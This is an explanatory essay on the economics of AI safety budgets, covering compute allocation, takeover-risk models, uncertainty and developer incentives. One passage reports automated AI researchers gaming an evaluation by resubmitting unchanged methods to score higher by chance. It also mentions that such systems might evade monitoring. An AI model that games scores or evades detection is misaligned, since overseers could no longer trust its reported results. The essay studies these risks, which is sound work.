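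Another objection is that willingness to pay for safety doesn't show how much society should spend on it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even if the risk is at the bottom of experts' range of estimates. The calculation assumes the payment would eliminate the risk, which no available measure would do. If the same payment removed only a hundredth of the risk, it would be a bad purchase, so the 10 per cent figure alone doesn't show how much society underspends.

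Jones includes the effectiveness of spending in his model, but he has no data for it. In his simulations, spending a year's national income removes anywhere from none to 99 per cent of the removable risk. He told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

### Dividing up a developer's computing power

Safety work uses compute as well as money. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and serving customers. In the November 2026 version of the paper, these shares start at 50, 5 and 45 per cent respectively. At these shares, what the paper calls the takeoff period, in which AI advances from automating the work of programmers to outperforming the top human experts, lasts 18 months.

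The risk in the model is a permanent loss of human control. Part of it builds up each month that a system of a given capability is in use, and part comes with each advance in capability, however fast the advance happens. Safety research produces knowledge that lowers all later risk by the same proportion. With a 5 per cent safety share, this knowledge halves the monthly risk about every eight months, relative to what it would be without the knowledge. With a 14.8 per cent share, the halving time is about six months. The gain is modest because Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows only with the square root of the safety share.

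A regulator wants to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible but limits how much service customers can lose. The main limit is 11.5 per cent of the service customers would otherwise receive during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. The extra compute for safety can come from customers or capability research.

If the compute for safety research comes from serving customers, AI advances on the same schedule and customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, AI advances more slowly. Safety knowledge then has longer to build up before each dangerous stage, but people are also exposed to each stage for longer. Customers lose too, because they wait longer for better systems and for the compute that becomes available when capability research finishes.

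How much that last delay matters depends on how much of the released compute customers could use. Gan finds that if customers will receive more than 63.5 per cent of all compute once the takeoff period ends, it is better to take the extra safety compute from them now. If they will receive less, it is better to slow capability research. Their share would be 45 per cent if they could use none of the compute that research releases and 95 per cent if they could use all of it.

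The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. If capability research already takes more than 64 per cent of compute, trimming it causes so little delay that the cut should fall on research, however much of the released compute customers could use. If research takes less than 42 per cent, the cut should fall on customers even if they could use none of the released compute. The threshold also ranges from 43 per cent to 240 per cent depending on how quickly extra service loses its value, and any figure above 100 per cent means that the cut should always fall on research.

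Developers' accounts give some evidence on the first of these inputs. Gan reports from Anthropic's filings that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that research should be worthwhile. But that figure includes free users and internal use, so the share that goes to capability research could still be below 64 per cent.

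### Where 75 and 25 per cent come from

Under the main limit on lost service, the best plan that takes compute only from customers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. It puts more than a third of compute into safety at the start and reduces that share as AI advances. The share starts high because early safety work protects against nearly all the risk still to come, and because customers lose less by giving up compute early, when there is less compute and the systems are weaker. Keeping the safety share constant at 14.8 per cent would lower the probability only to 58 per cent. Allowing cuts to capability research as well would reduce the 51 per cent by at most one percentage point.

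Gan also reports a fall in the probability of catastrophe from 25 to 14 per cent, which is the same result with a different starting point. In the model, this probability is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total risk that builds up over the takeoff period. The plan reduces H by about 49 per cent, whatever its starting value.

| Starting probability | H before | H after | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
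| 75% | 1.39 | 0.71 | 51% |
| 25% | 0.29 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 3% |

The starting probabilities are assumptions. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 25 per cent is a 2022 estimate by another group, Samotsvety Forecasting, of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Gan describes the numbers as a conditional scenario built from risk judgements. A reader who thinks either probability is too high can replace it without changing anything else in the model.

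The 49 per cent reduction also depends on a judgement. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability from 75 to 40 per cent, a figure taken from the same worked example. The best customer-funded plan reaches 43 per cent if the pause would instead lower the probability to 30 per cent, and 58 per cent if the pause would lower it only to 50.

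Making safety research less productive while holding the underlying danger fixed has a much larger effect. If safety research is a quarter as productive, the probability of catastrophe is 97.9 per cent at the starting shares, and a constant safety share of 14.5 per cent lowers it only to 96.8 per cent. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. If the danger continues in full, the probability is above 99 per cent with the same safety share.

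### What a test of a safeguard can measure

Neither Jones nor Gan estimates effectiveness from observations of safety work. The evidence on how much developers spend is better. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, although that figure relies on staff's best-effort labels. This estimate measures s, but the model also requires an estimate of how that spending affects p.

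A developer can estimate how large the expected losses from harmful requests must be for a specific safeguard to be worth using. Suppose an AI system costs $100 million a year to run, and a filter that screens requests adds 5 per cent to that. In tests, the filter stops 95 per cent of harmful requests but also refuses 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. If customers make a billion harmless requests a year and each wrongful refusal costs the developer $1, refusals add $1 million to the filter's $5 million running cost. The filter is worth using if harmful requests would otherwise cause expected losses of more than $6 million ÷ 0.95, or about $6.3 million, a year.

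If engineers then run the same filter for 1 per cent of the system's cost, the total falls to $2 million and the break-even loss to about $2.1 million. A later, cheaper version of a safeguard can therefore be worth using much more widely, even if it stops no more harmful requests than the first.

Estimating the probability of harm from such a test takes further steps. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting past the filter, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The filter reduces that person's chance of success by about a third, not by 95 per cent, unless the developer also detects and blocks repeated attempts. The developer would also need to know how many people would try and how often a successful request leads to harm.

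Even a complete answer would apply only to misuse through requests. It would not show how much research reduces the chance that a future system escapes control, which is the effectiveness required for Gan's model. The tests are best suited to setting budgets for ordinary, repeated failures, where the developer can later check its estimate against what happened.

### Two curves through the same two points

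A before-and-after test gives two observations, which are not enough to identify a curve. Suppose that every harmful request gets through when a developer spends nothing on filtering, and 1 per cent get through when it spends 99. A power law and an exponential both fit these results exactly:

- Power law: p = 1/(1 + s)
- Exponential: p = 0.01^(s/99)

The two curves lead to similar recommended budgets when the stakes are 10,000, but when the stakes are 1,000,000, one budget is more than four times the other.

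| Stakes | Best budget, power law | Best budget, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99 | 132 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 231 |

As before, a hundredfold rise in the stakes adds a fixed amount, here 99, to the best budget on the exponential curve, but multiplies the best budget by about ten on the power law. A developer that assumes the exponential curve and spends 231 expects about 1 harmful request in 46,000 to get through, but if the power law is right, 1 in 232 will.

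A third test would help distinguish the exponential from the power law, and it need not be expensive. If the developer halves its spending to 49.5, the exponential predicts that 10 per cent of harmful requests will get through, and the power law predicts about 2 per cent. With 1,000 test requests, that is about 100 failures under the exponential and about 20 under the power law.

This result still wouldn't settle what happens at higher spending. The failure rate could follow the exponential up to a spending level of 99 and then flatten, because some harmful requests look harmless to any filter. The developer therefore has to test near the budget it is considering. At a spending level of 198, the exponential predicts 1 failure in 10,000 requests and the power law predicts about 50. A small test set can't reliably distinguish the two, since a filter that handles 100 requests without a failure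 could easily be on either curve.

The same ambiguity affects Jones's recommendations. In his baseline, he assumes that spending one year's national income would halve the removable risk, which fixes only one point on the risk curve. If the curve were a power law through that point, the best amount to spend at an initial risk of 10 per cent would be about 12 per cent of income a year, compared with 15.8 per cent on his exponential curve. Both figures count ten years of cost.

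### Reporting a range

A single recommended budget can mislead, even if it is an average. In Jones's simulations, the average is 8.1 per cent, but a third of runs recommend spending nothing and the rest average about 12 per cent. These results also depend on the ranges that Jones chose for the inputs, so although 65 per cent of runs recommend spending at least 1 per cent, this does not mean that there is a 65 per cent chance that such spending is right.

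The break-even point is usually more informative. A result such as "spend nothing if the initial risk is below 2.4 per cent" lets readers apply their own estimate of the risk, provided the modeller also states the assumed effectiveness. Gan's limits of 42 and 64 per cent serve the same purpose for the share of compute that goes to capability research. Labelling each input as measured, judged or chosen also helps. In Jones's model, the value of a statistical life is supported by evidence, the initial risk is a judgement, and the weight on future generations is a moral choice that data cannot settle.

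A developer that must set one budget without knowing the curve can compare the cost of each possible mistake. The table shows how much more each budget costs than the best one, for the filtering example with stakes of 1,000,000.

| Budget | Extra cost if the power law is right | Extra cost if the exponential is right |
|---|---|---|
| 231 | 2,542 | 0 |
| 572 | 318 | 319 |
| 999 | 0 | 746 |

A budget of 572 keeps the worst mistake as small as possible, though it is not the best choice under either curve. Choosing a budget this way is called minimax regret, and it doesn't require probabilities for the two curves. If the developer has good reason to think one curve is much more likely, it should put more weight on that curve's column.

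Gan uses the same rule to choose fixed shares of compute when the regulator does not know which of 13 possibilities describes how safety research works. At the main limit on lost service, not knowing raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points in the ten cases where safety research does not also advance capability. In the other three, the increase can reach 5.9 points if customers can use all the compute that research releases. When choosing the shares, the regulator gains more from learning whether safety research also speeds up capability than from a better estimate of how productive that research is.

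## Checking which results depend on the assumptions

Take the claim that safety spending should rise in proportion to capability. It sounds like common sense, but some cost models support it and others contradict it. A reader can find out what the claim assumes in five steps:

1. Restate the claim with units.
2. Find the assumption that produces its sign.
3. Replace one functional form at a time.
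4. Look for corners and jumps.
5. Move together the parameters that move together in reality.

### The five steps applied to one claim

"Capability" needs a unit, since a claim about proportions can hold for METR's time horizon and fail for Epoch AI's index. "Spending" also needs one, because it could mean dollars, dollars per use or a share of the developer's compute. One testable version of the claim is that a developer should spend ten times as many dollars on one-off safety measures when the time horizon grows tenfold.

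More capability calls for more safety spending only if we assume that the loss per failure grows proportionally faster than the marginal effectiveness of spending declines. For spending to grow in strict proportion to the time horizon, we need a much stronger assumption. If p = 1/s, the best budget is the square root of the stakes, so a tenfold budget requires stakes a hundred times as large. With deployment unchanged, the loss per failure must therefore grow with the square of the time horizon.

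The next table starts from that assumption, with stakes of 10,000, and changes one thing in each row. The constants in each curve make every budget start at 100.

| Change to the model | Best budget now | Best budget when capability is ten times as high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 |
| Loss per failure grows in proportion to capability | 100 | 316 |
| Failure probability falls exponentially with spending | 100 | 171 |
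| Failure probability falls with the square root of spending | 100 | 2,154 |

The direction survives in every row, but the proportion does not.

Corner solutions can also reverse the direction of a result. In the first row, safety spending and the remaining losses together cost 200 now and 2,000 when capability is ten times as high. If releasing the system earns 1,500 regardless of capability, the developer should raise its safety budget to 750 as capability grows to 7.5 times its present level. Beyond that point the total cost exceeds the earnings, so the developer should withhold the system and spend nothing on making it safe to release. This drop in spending doesn't occur if earnings grow in proportion to capability. *The Economics of p(doom)* has the same kind of corner solution. Its planner would never develop advanced AI if the risk of extinction continued indefinitely and rose with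 consumption, even if the AI raised economic growth to 30 per cent a year.

The fifth step matters most for AI, because other quantities usually change along with capability. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in capability raises deployment by n per cent, the loss per failure by l per cent, and the amount of safety a dollar buys by k per cent. If p = 1/s, where s is now the amount of safety bought, the best budget in dollars rises by (n + l − k)/2 per cent.

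| n | l | k | Best budget when capability rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 times as large |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 32 times as large |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 times as large |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.2 times as large |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Unchanged |

Spending should rise in proportion to capability only if n + l − k equals 2. Growing harm is evidence only about l. Deployment (n) may rise with capability because better systems attract customers, or fall, as in Choi's model. The value of k depends on whether AI can do safety work.

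### When AI makes safety work cheaper

There is now some evidence that it can. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and set them to train ten faults out of small language models, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

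For each fault, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip and saw how it scored. They could not see the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. The evaluator disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

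For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the automated researchers found a better method than the best human proposal, after 6.4 hours on average.

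An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. At those rates, five automated researchers working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, and one person working for eight hours costs $1,200. The $130 excludes the chips, the monitoring and the human work of building benchmarks.

The comparison also favours the automated researchers, because the people could not test and revise their ideas and the winning automated score was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released version after Anthropic's full training.

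Cheaper safety work can lower or raise the budget a developer should choose. With p = 1/s, a developer whose dollar buys four times as much safety should halve its spending, and its failure probability still halves. But in the earlier example of a defence that capability erodes, a developer with stakes of 100 spent nothing once halving the risk took 100 units of spending. If the same price cut reduces the spending needed to halve the risk to 25, the developer should spend 25. So AI help may lower the budget where defence already works and raise it where defence was too expensive to be worthwhile.

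The price may also fall for only some of the work. The study covered faults that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and did not test whether the improvements last through long further training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is hard to supervise. Even if no AI system sabotages the research, its results could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice.

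Suppose a developer faces a measurable danger and a hard-to-supervise one, each with stakes of 10,000 and p = 1/s. It spends 100 on each. Automation then makes work on the measurable danger 100 times cheaper, so the developer needs to spend only 10 on it. It should still spend 100 on the other danger, which now takes 91 per cent of the budget. If the developer wrongly believes that automation works equally well on both, it will also cut its spending on the hard-to-supervise danger to 10. It will expect a loss of 10 from that danger but face one of 1,000.

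Monitoring caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that a system trying harder to evade detection could do worse. They also expect that if serious faults appear only during days of continuous work, each experiment will take much longer and alignment will improve more slowly than capability. That would keep k low for the most important dangers.

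### Safety knowledge takes time

In a static model, the developer can buy safety at once. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats safety as a stock of knowledge that takes time to build. In this model, a regulator promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. Development at full speed takes 18 months, so the developer has at most 30 months.

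Without any safety knowledge, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If the developer spends all of its compute on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the total is about 17 months. A larger budget cannot shorten this time by much, because a twentyfold increase in safety's share of compute, from 5 to 100 per cent, makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

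If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months are not enough, and no budget can keep both promises. The formula s + N·p·L cannot show this limit because it has no date by which s must take effect.

Gan also describes a plan that can work, in which the developer spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The developer keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the assumed value. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. As in Gan's other paper, the figures are based on judgements.

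If knowledge takes time to build, spending that keeps pace with capability may still come too late. Gan's paper on dividing up compute finds that safety should get its largest share at the start. In growth models by Jones and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, societies instead move resources towards safety as they grow richer. Gan traces the difference to three assumptions in the compute model: lost services count equally at every date, the danger ends with the takeoff period, and learning depends on safety's share of compute rather than the amount.

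Part of the disagreement comes from a difference in units. Compute grows eightfold over Gan's 18 months. If safety's share of compute fell from 36 to 9 per cent over that time, the amount of compute used for safety would still double.

### Why models of learning disagree about delay

Waiting can also reveal whether a technology is harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. In its example, the new technology has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful. If it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a later one less likely, so society should adopt the technology gradually.

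In the model, the damage in each sector grows with the quality of the technology. This leads to the most surprising result, that society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly if the potential damage is large. Faster improvement makes a mistake more damaging. It also puts more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them.

Acemoglu and Lensman separate partial from full comparative statics. The partial result compares two growth rates while holding fixed how good the new technology already is. The full result also accounts for a faster-growing technology being better at any later date, which favours adoption. The table gives solutions to their formula for the two growth rates they use.

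| | New technology improves 0.6 points a year faster than the old | 1.8 points a year faster |
|---|---|---|
| First sector adopts | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Sectors using it in year 20 | 3% | 5% |
| Sectors using it in year 30 | 29% | 14% |
| Sectors using it in year 40 | 78% | 30% |
| Last sector adopts | Year 43 | Year 59 |

For about the first 22 years, adoption of the faster-improving technology should be at least as high as adoption of the slower-improving one. The surprising result, that it should be lower, holds only after that. This result also reverses in sectors where the damage from a disaster would be smaller than the technology's benefits.

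The case for waiting depends on how society learns about the technology's harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns as time passes, however little it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning and compares it with learning by doing, in which harms show up only through use.

His model has two periods. Suppose each unit of use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the AI is harmful, also does damage of 4. With learning by doing, the chance of discovering harm in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so full adoption always reveals whether the AI is harmful. With lab learning, assume the chance is 50 per cent whatever the rate of adoption. The table shows the best rate of adoption in the first period, ignoring discounting.

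| | Harm is 20% likely | Harm is 28% likely |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 100% | 0 |
| Learning by doing, reversible | 100% | 100% |
| Learning by doing, irreversible | 67% | 43% |
| Lab learning, reversible | 100% | 0 |
| Lab learning, irreversible | 0 | 0 |

(The manuscript prints a different formula for partial adoption, but the figures here are the ones that maximise the objective it states.)

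When harm is 28 per cent likely, adoption loses 0.12 on average in the first period. That loss is still worth accepting if society can reverse adoption, because there is a 72 per cent chance of learning that the AI is safe and then gaining 1. When harm is 20 per cent likely, adoption has a positive expected value, but society should still wait if the laboratory might reveal harm and early adoption would be permanent. Two economists who agree on every probability could therefore disagree about a pause because they make different assumptions about whether adoption can be reversed.

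Which row applies depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well where conditions in the laboratory resemble those in use, as with medicines, and less well where people change their behaviour in response to AI. For example, students might lose motivation when AI can write their essays, and a short trial could miss that. But learning by doing doesn't help with a catastrophe that nobody recovers from, because people would discover the harm only when it happened.

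A regulator may have to act without knowing how the learning works. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from waiting. They show that a cap on how fast a technology can expand, adjusted as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case guarantee.

### When the effectiveness of a defence is uncertain

So far we have assumed that the developer knows how well its spending works. If it doesn't, putting the average effectiveness into the formula can give a budget that is too high or too low.

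Let the stakes be 10,000 and the failure probability be exp(−as), where s is spending and a is the effectiveness of each unit of spending. The average value of a is 0.01 in every row of the table. Where a has two possible values, they are equally likely.

| Possible values of a | Best budget | Expected loss at that budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 for certain | 461 | 100 |
| 0.005 or 0.015 | 645 | 199 |
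| 0 or 0.02 | 230 | 5,050 |

Moderate uncertainty about the defence raises the best budget here, but severe uncertainty lowers it. In the second row, nearly all the expected loss comes from the case in which the defence is weak. More spending still helps in that case, so the developer should buy extra. In the third row, the defence may be useless, in which case no budget helps. The developer should then plan for the case in which the defence works, where each unit is twice as effective as the average and a smaller budget is enough.

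A low budget in the third row may mean that the developer should first find out whether the defence works. It does not mean that the danger is small. Suppose that releasing the system would earn 3,000. Spending and expected loss in the third row total 5,280, so the developer should not release the system without more information. If a test showed that a is 0.02, spending and expected loss would total only 315, and the developer would gain 2,685 by releasing the system. There is an even chance of that result, so the test is worth up to about 1,340. Most of this value comes from the option not to release. If the developer were going to release the system whatever the test showed, the test would be worth only about 120.

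Average productivity is also a poor guide to learning time. Suppose safety research is equally likely to be half as productive as Gan assumes or one and a half times as productive. The minimum learning time is then about 34 or 11 months, with an average of 23, compared with 17 months at average productivity. The developer would miss the 30-month limit half the time, even though both averages are within it. A regulator that promises a ceiling therefore has to plan for the lowest productivity it cannot rule out.

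### Developers that do not optimise

All of these budgets rest on the assumption that somebody compares costs with benefits and buys the most effective safety measures first. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines when this describes an AI company fairly. In the model it discusses, a developer will give up only a limited amount of a system's usefulness for safety. Someone who wants more safety can either invent measures that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness or persuade the developer to accept a larger loss.

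Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, thinks the model fits a "rushed reasonable developer", which shares the outsider's concerns but cannot slow down much, perhaps because a reckless rival is a year behind. For this developer, a bigger lead can justify more spending on safety because extra speed is then worth less. This is one way capability could raise the safety budget, though the effect is weaker if rivals quickly copy the developer's advances.

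The model can also fit a developer that cares less about safety but bargains with people who care more. For example, valuable employees might threaten to leave unless the company spends a fixed amount on safety. If those employees choose how to spend the money, they will pick the measures that reduce risk most per dollar.

Pressure from people with other priorities has a different effect. A company facing public criticism has a reason to spend money on whatever quiets the critics. The following example uses invented figures for four possible measures.

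| Measure | Cost | Expected loss prevented | Public approval gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of AI agents inside the company | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Security audit | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Publicity campaign about safety | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Warning labels | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The next table compares a developer that prevents as much loss as its budget allows with one that seeks as much approval as its budget allows.

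| | Loss prevented by the efficient developer | Loss prevented by the approval-seeking developer |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 4 | 40 | 2 |
| Budget of 6 | 52 | 14 |
| Budget of 4, monitoring at half price | 52 | 2 |

Cheaper monitoring helps the efficient developer as much as a larger budget does, but it does not help the other developer. Advising a company under this kind of pressure to increase its safety budget, without specifying what to buy, is poor advice. Outsiders may do better to ask for specific measures they can check. Redwood Research favours AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a system with bad intentions, partly because outsiders can evaluate it more reliably than alignment.

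A legal limit on total risk could in principle restore the efficient choice, because the developer would look for the cheapest way to meet it. Redwood Research doubts this will happen. It expects companies to impose perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of AI takeover per year, a risk so high that any government that believed the figures would take far more drastic action. It therefore expects official risk assessments to understate the danger. It thinks both kinds of decision-making will shape dangerous AI, so the optimising model will describe some choices well and others badly.

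### The case for simple models, and the charge against them

A simple model can reveal a premise that is easy to miss in a verbal argument. "We should pause until we understand the harms" assumes that understanding will grow during the pause, and Gans's table shows how much depends on that assumption. Similarly, Tsoy's model and the one by Laufer and colleagues reach conflicting results about weak regulation because their assumptions differ. People who disagree can then look for evidence about those assumptions.

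A model can also show that an inference is invalid. "Failures are becoming more harmful, so we should spend more on preventing them" fails as a general rule because the eroding defence is a consistent case in which spending should fall. This case doesn't need to be realistic to refute the rule, but it would have to be realistic to justify cutting a real safety budget.

Critics of simple models say that modellers can choose premises to suit a conclusion. Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, calls a model a chameleon when its assumptions have doubtful connections to the real world but people still apply its conclusions there uncritically. He rejects the defence that nobody should judge a model by its assumptions, and the idea that all models deserve equal standing until decisive tests arrive. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, highlights his phrase "theoretical cherry picking"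 and quotes his account of how a chameleon begins, in which someone builds a model with terms that seem related to reality and assumptions just plausible enough that nobody dismisses them at once.

An author who wanted a particular answer from a model of AI safety spending could get it by choosing assumptions to suit, without making a mistake in the algebra. From the same present budget of 100, the curves and growth rates above give recommended budgets from 100 to more than 3,000 after a tenfold rise in capability, and each assumption sounds reasonable alone. Robustness checks only partly address this problem, because the author usually chooses those too. Choi's appendix is more persuasive than most because it includes the case in which the main result disappears.

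Measuring the assumption that produces a result would provide better evidence. For the claim about proportional spending, that means estimating n, l and k. Developers already have deployment records they could use to estimate n. They could estimate k for a particular fault by recording the cost of reducing it to the same level in each new model. Estimating l is harder because a more capable system usually also has wider permissions and different users, which can affect the loss per failure. A developer could separate these effects by giving an old and a new system the same permissions in a test environment and comparing the damage when each fails, though this would reveal little about harms that the environment cannot reproduce.

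A model is also more credible if it correctly predicts something that its author did not use to build it. The author could publish the prediction, and the result that would count against it, before collecting the data. Chen and colleagues similarly required their automated researchers to submit a fixed description of each method before seeing its score. An economist could state how far failures should fall if a developer doubles its safety budget, then compare that prediction with what happens.
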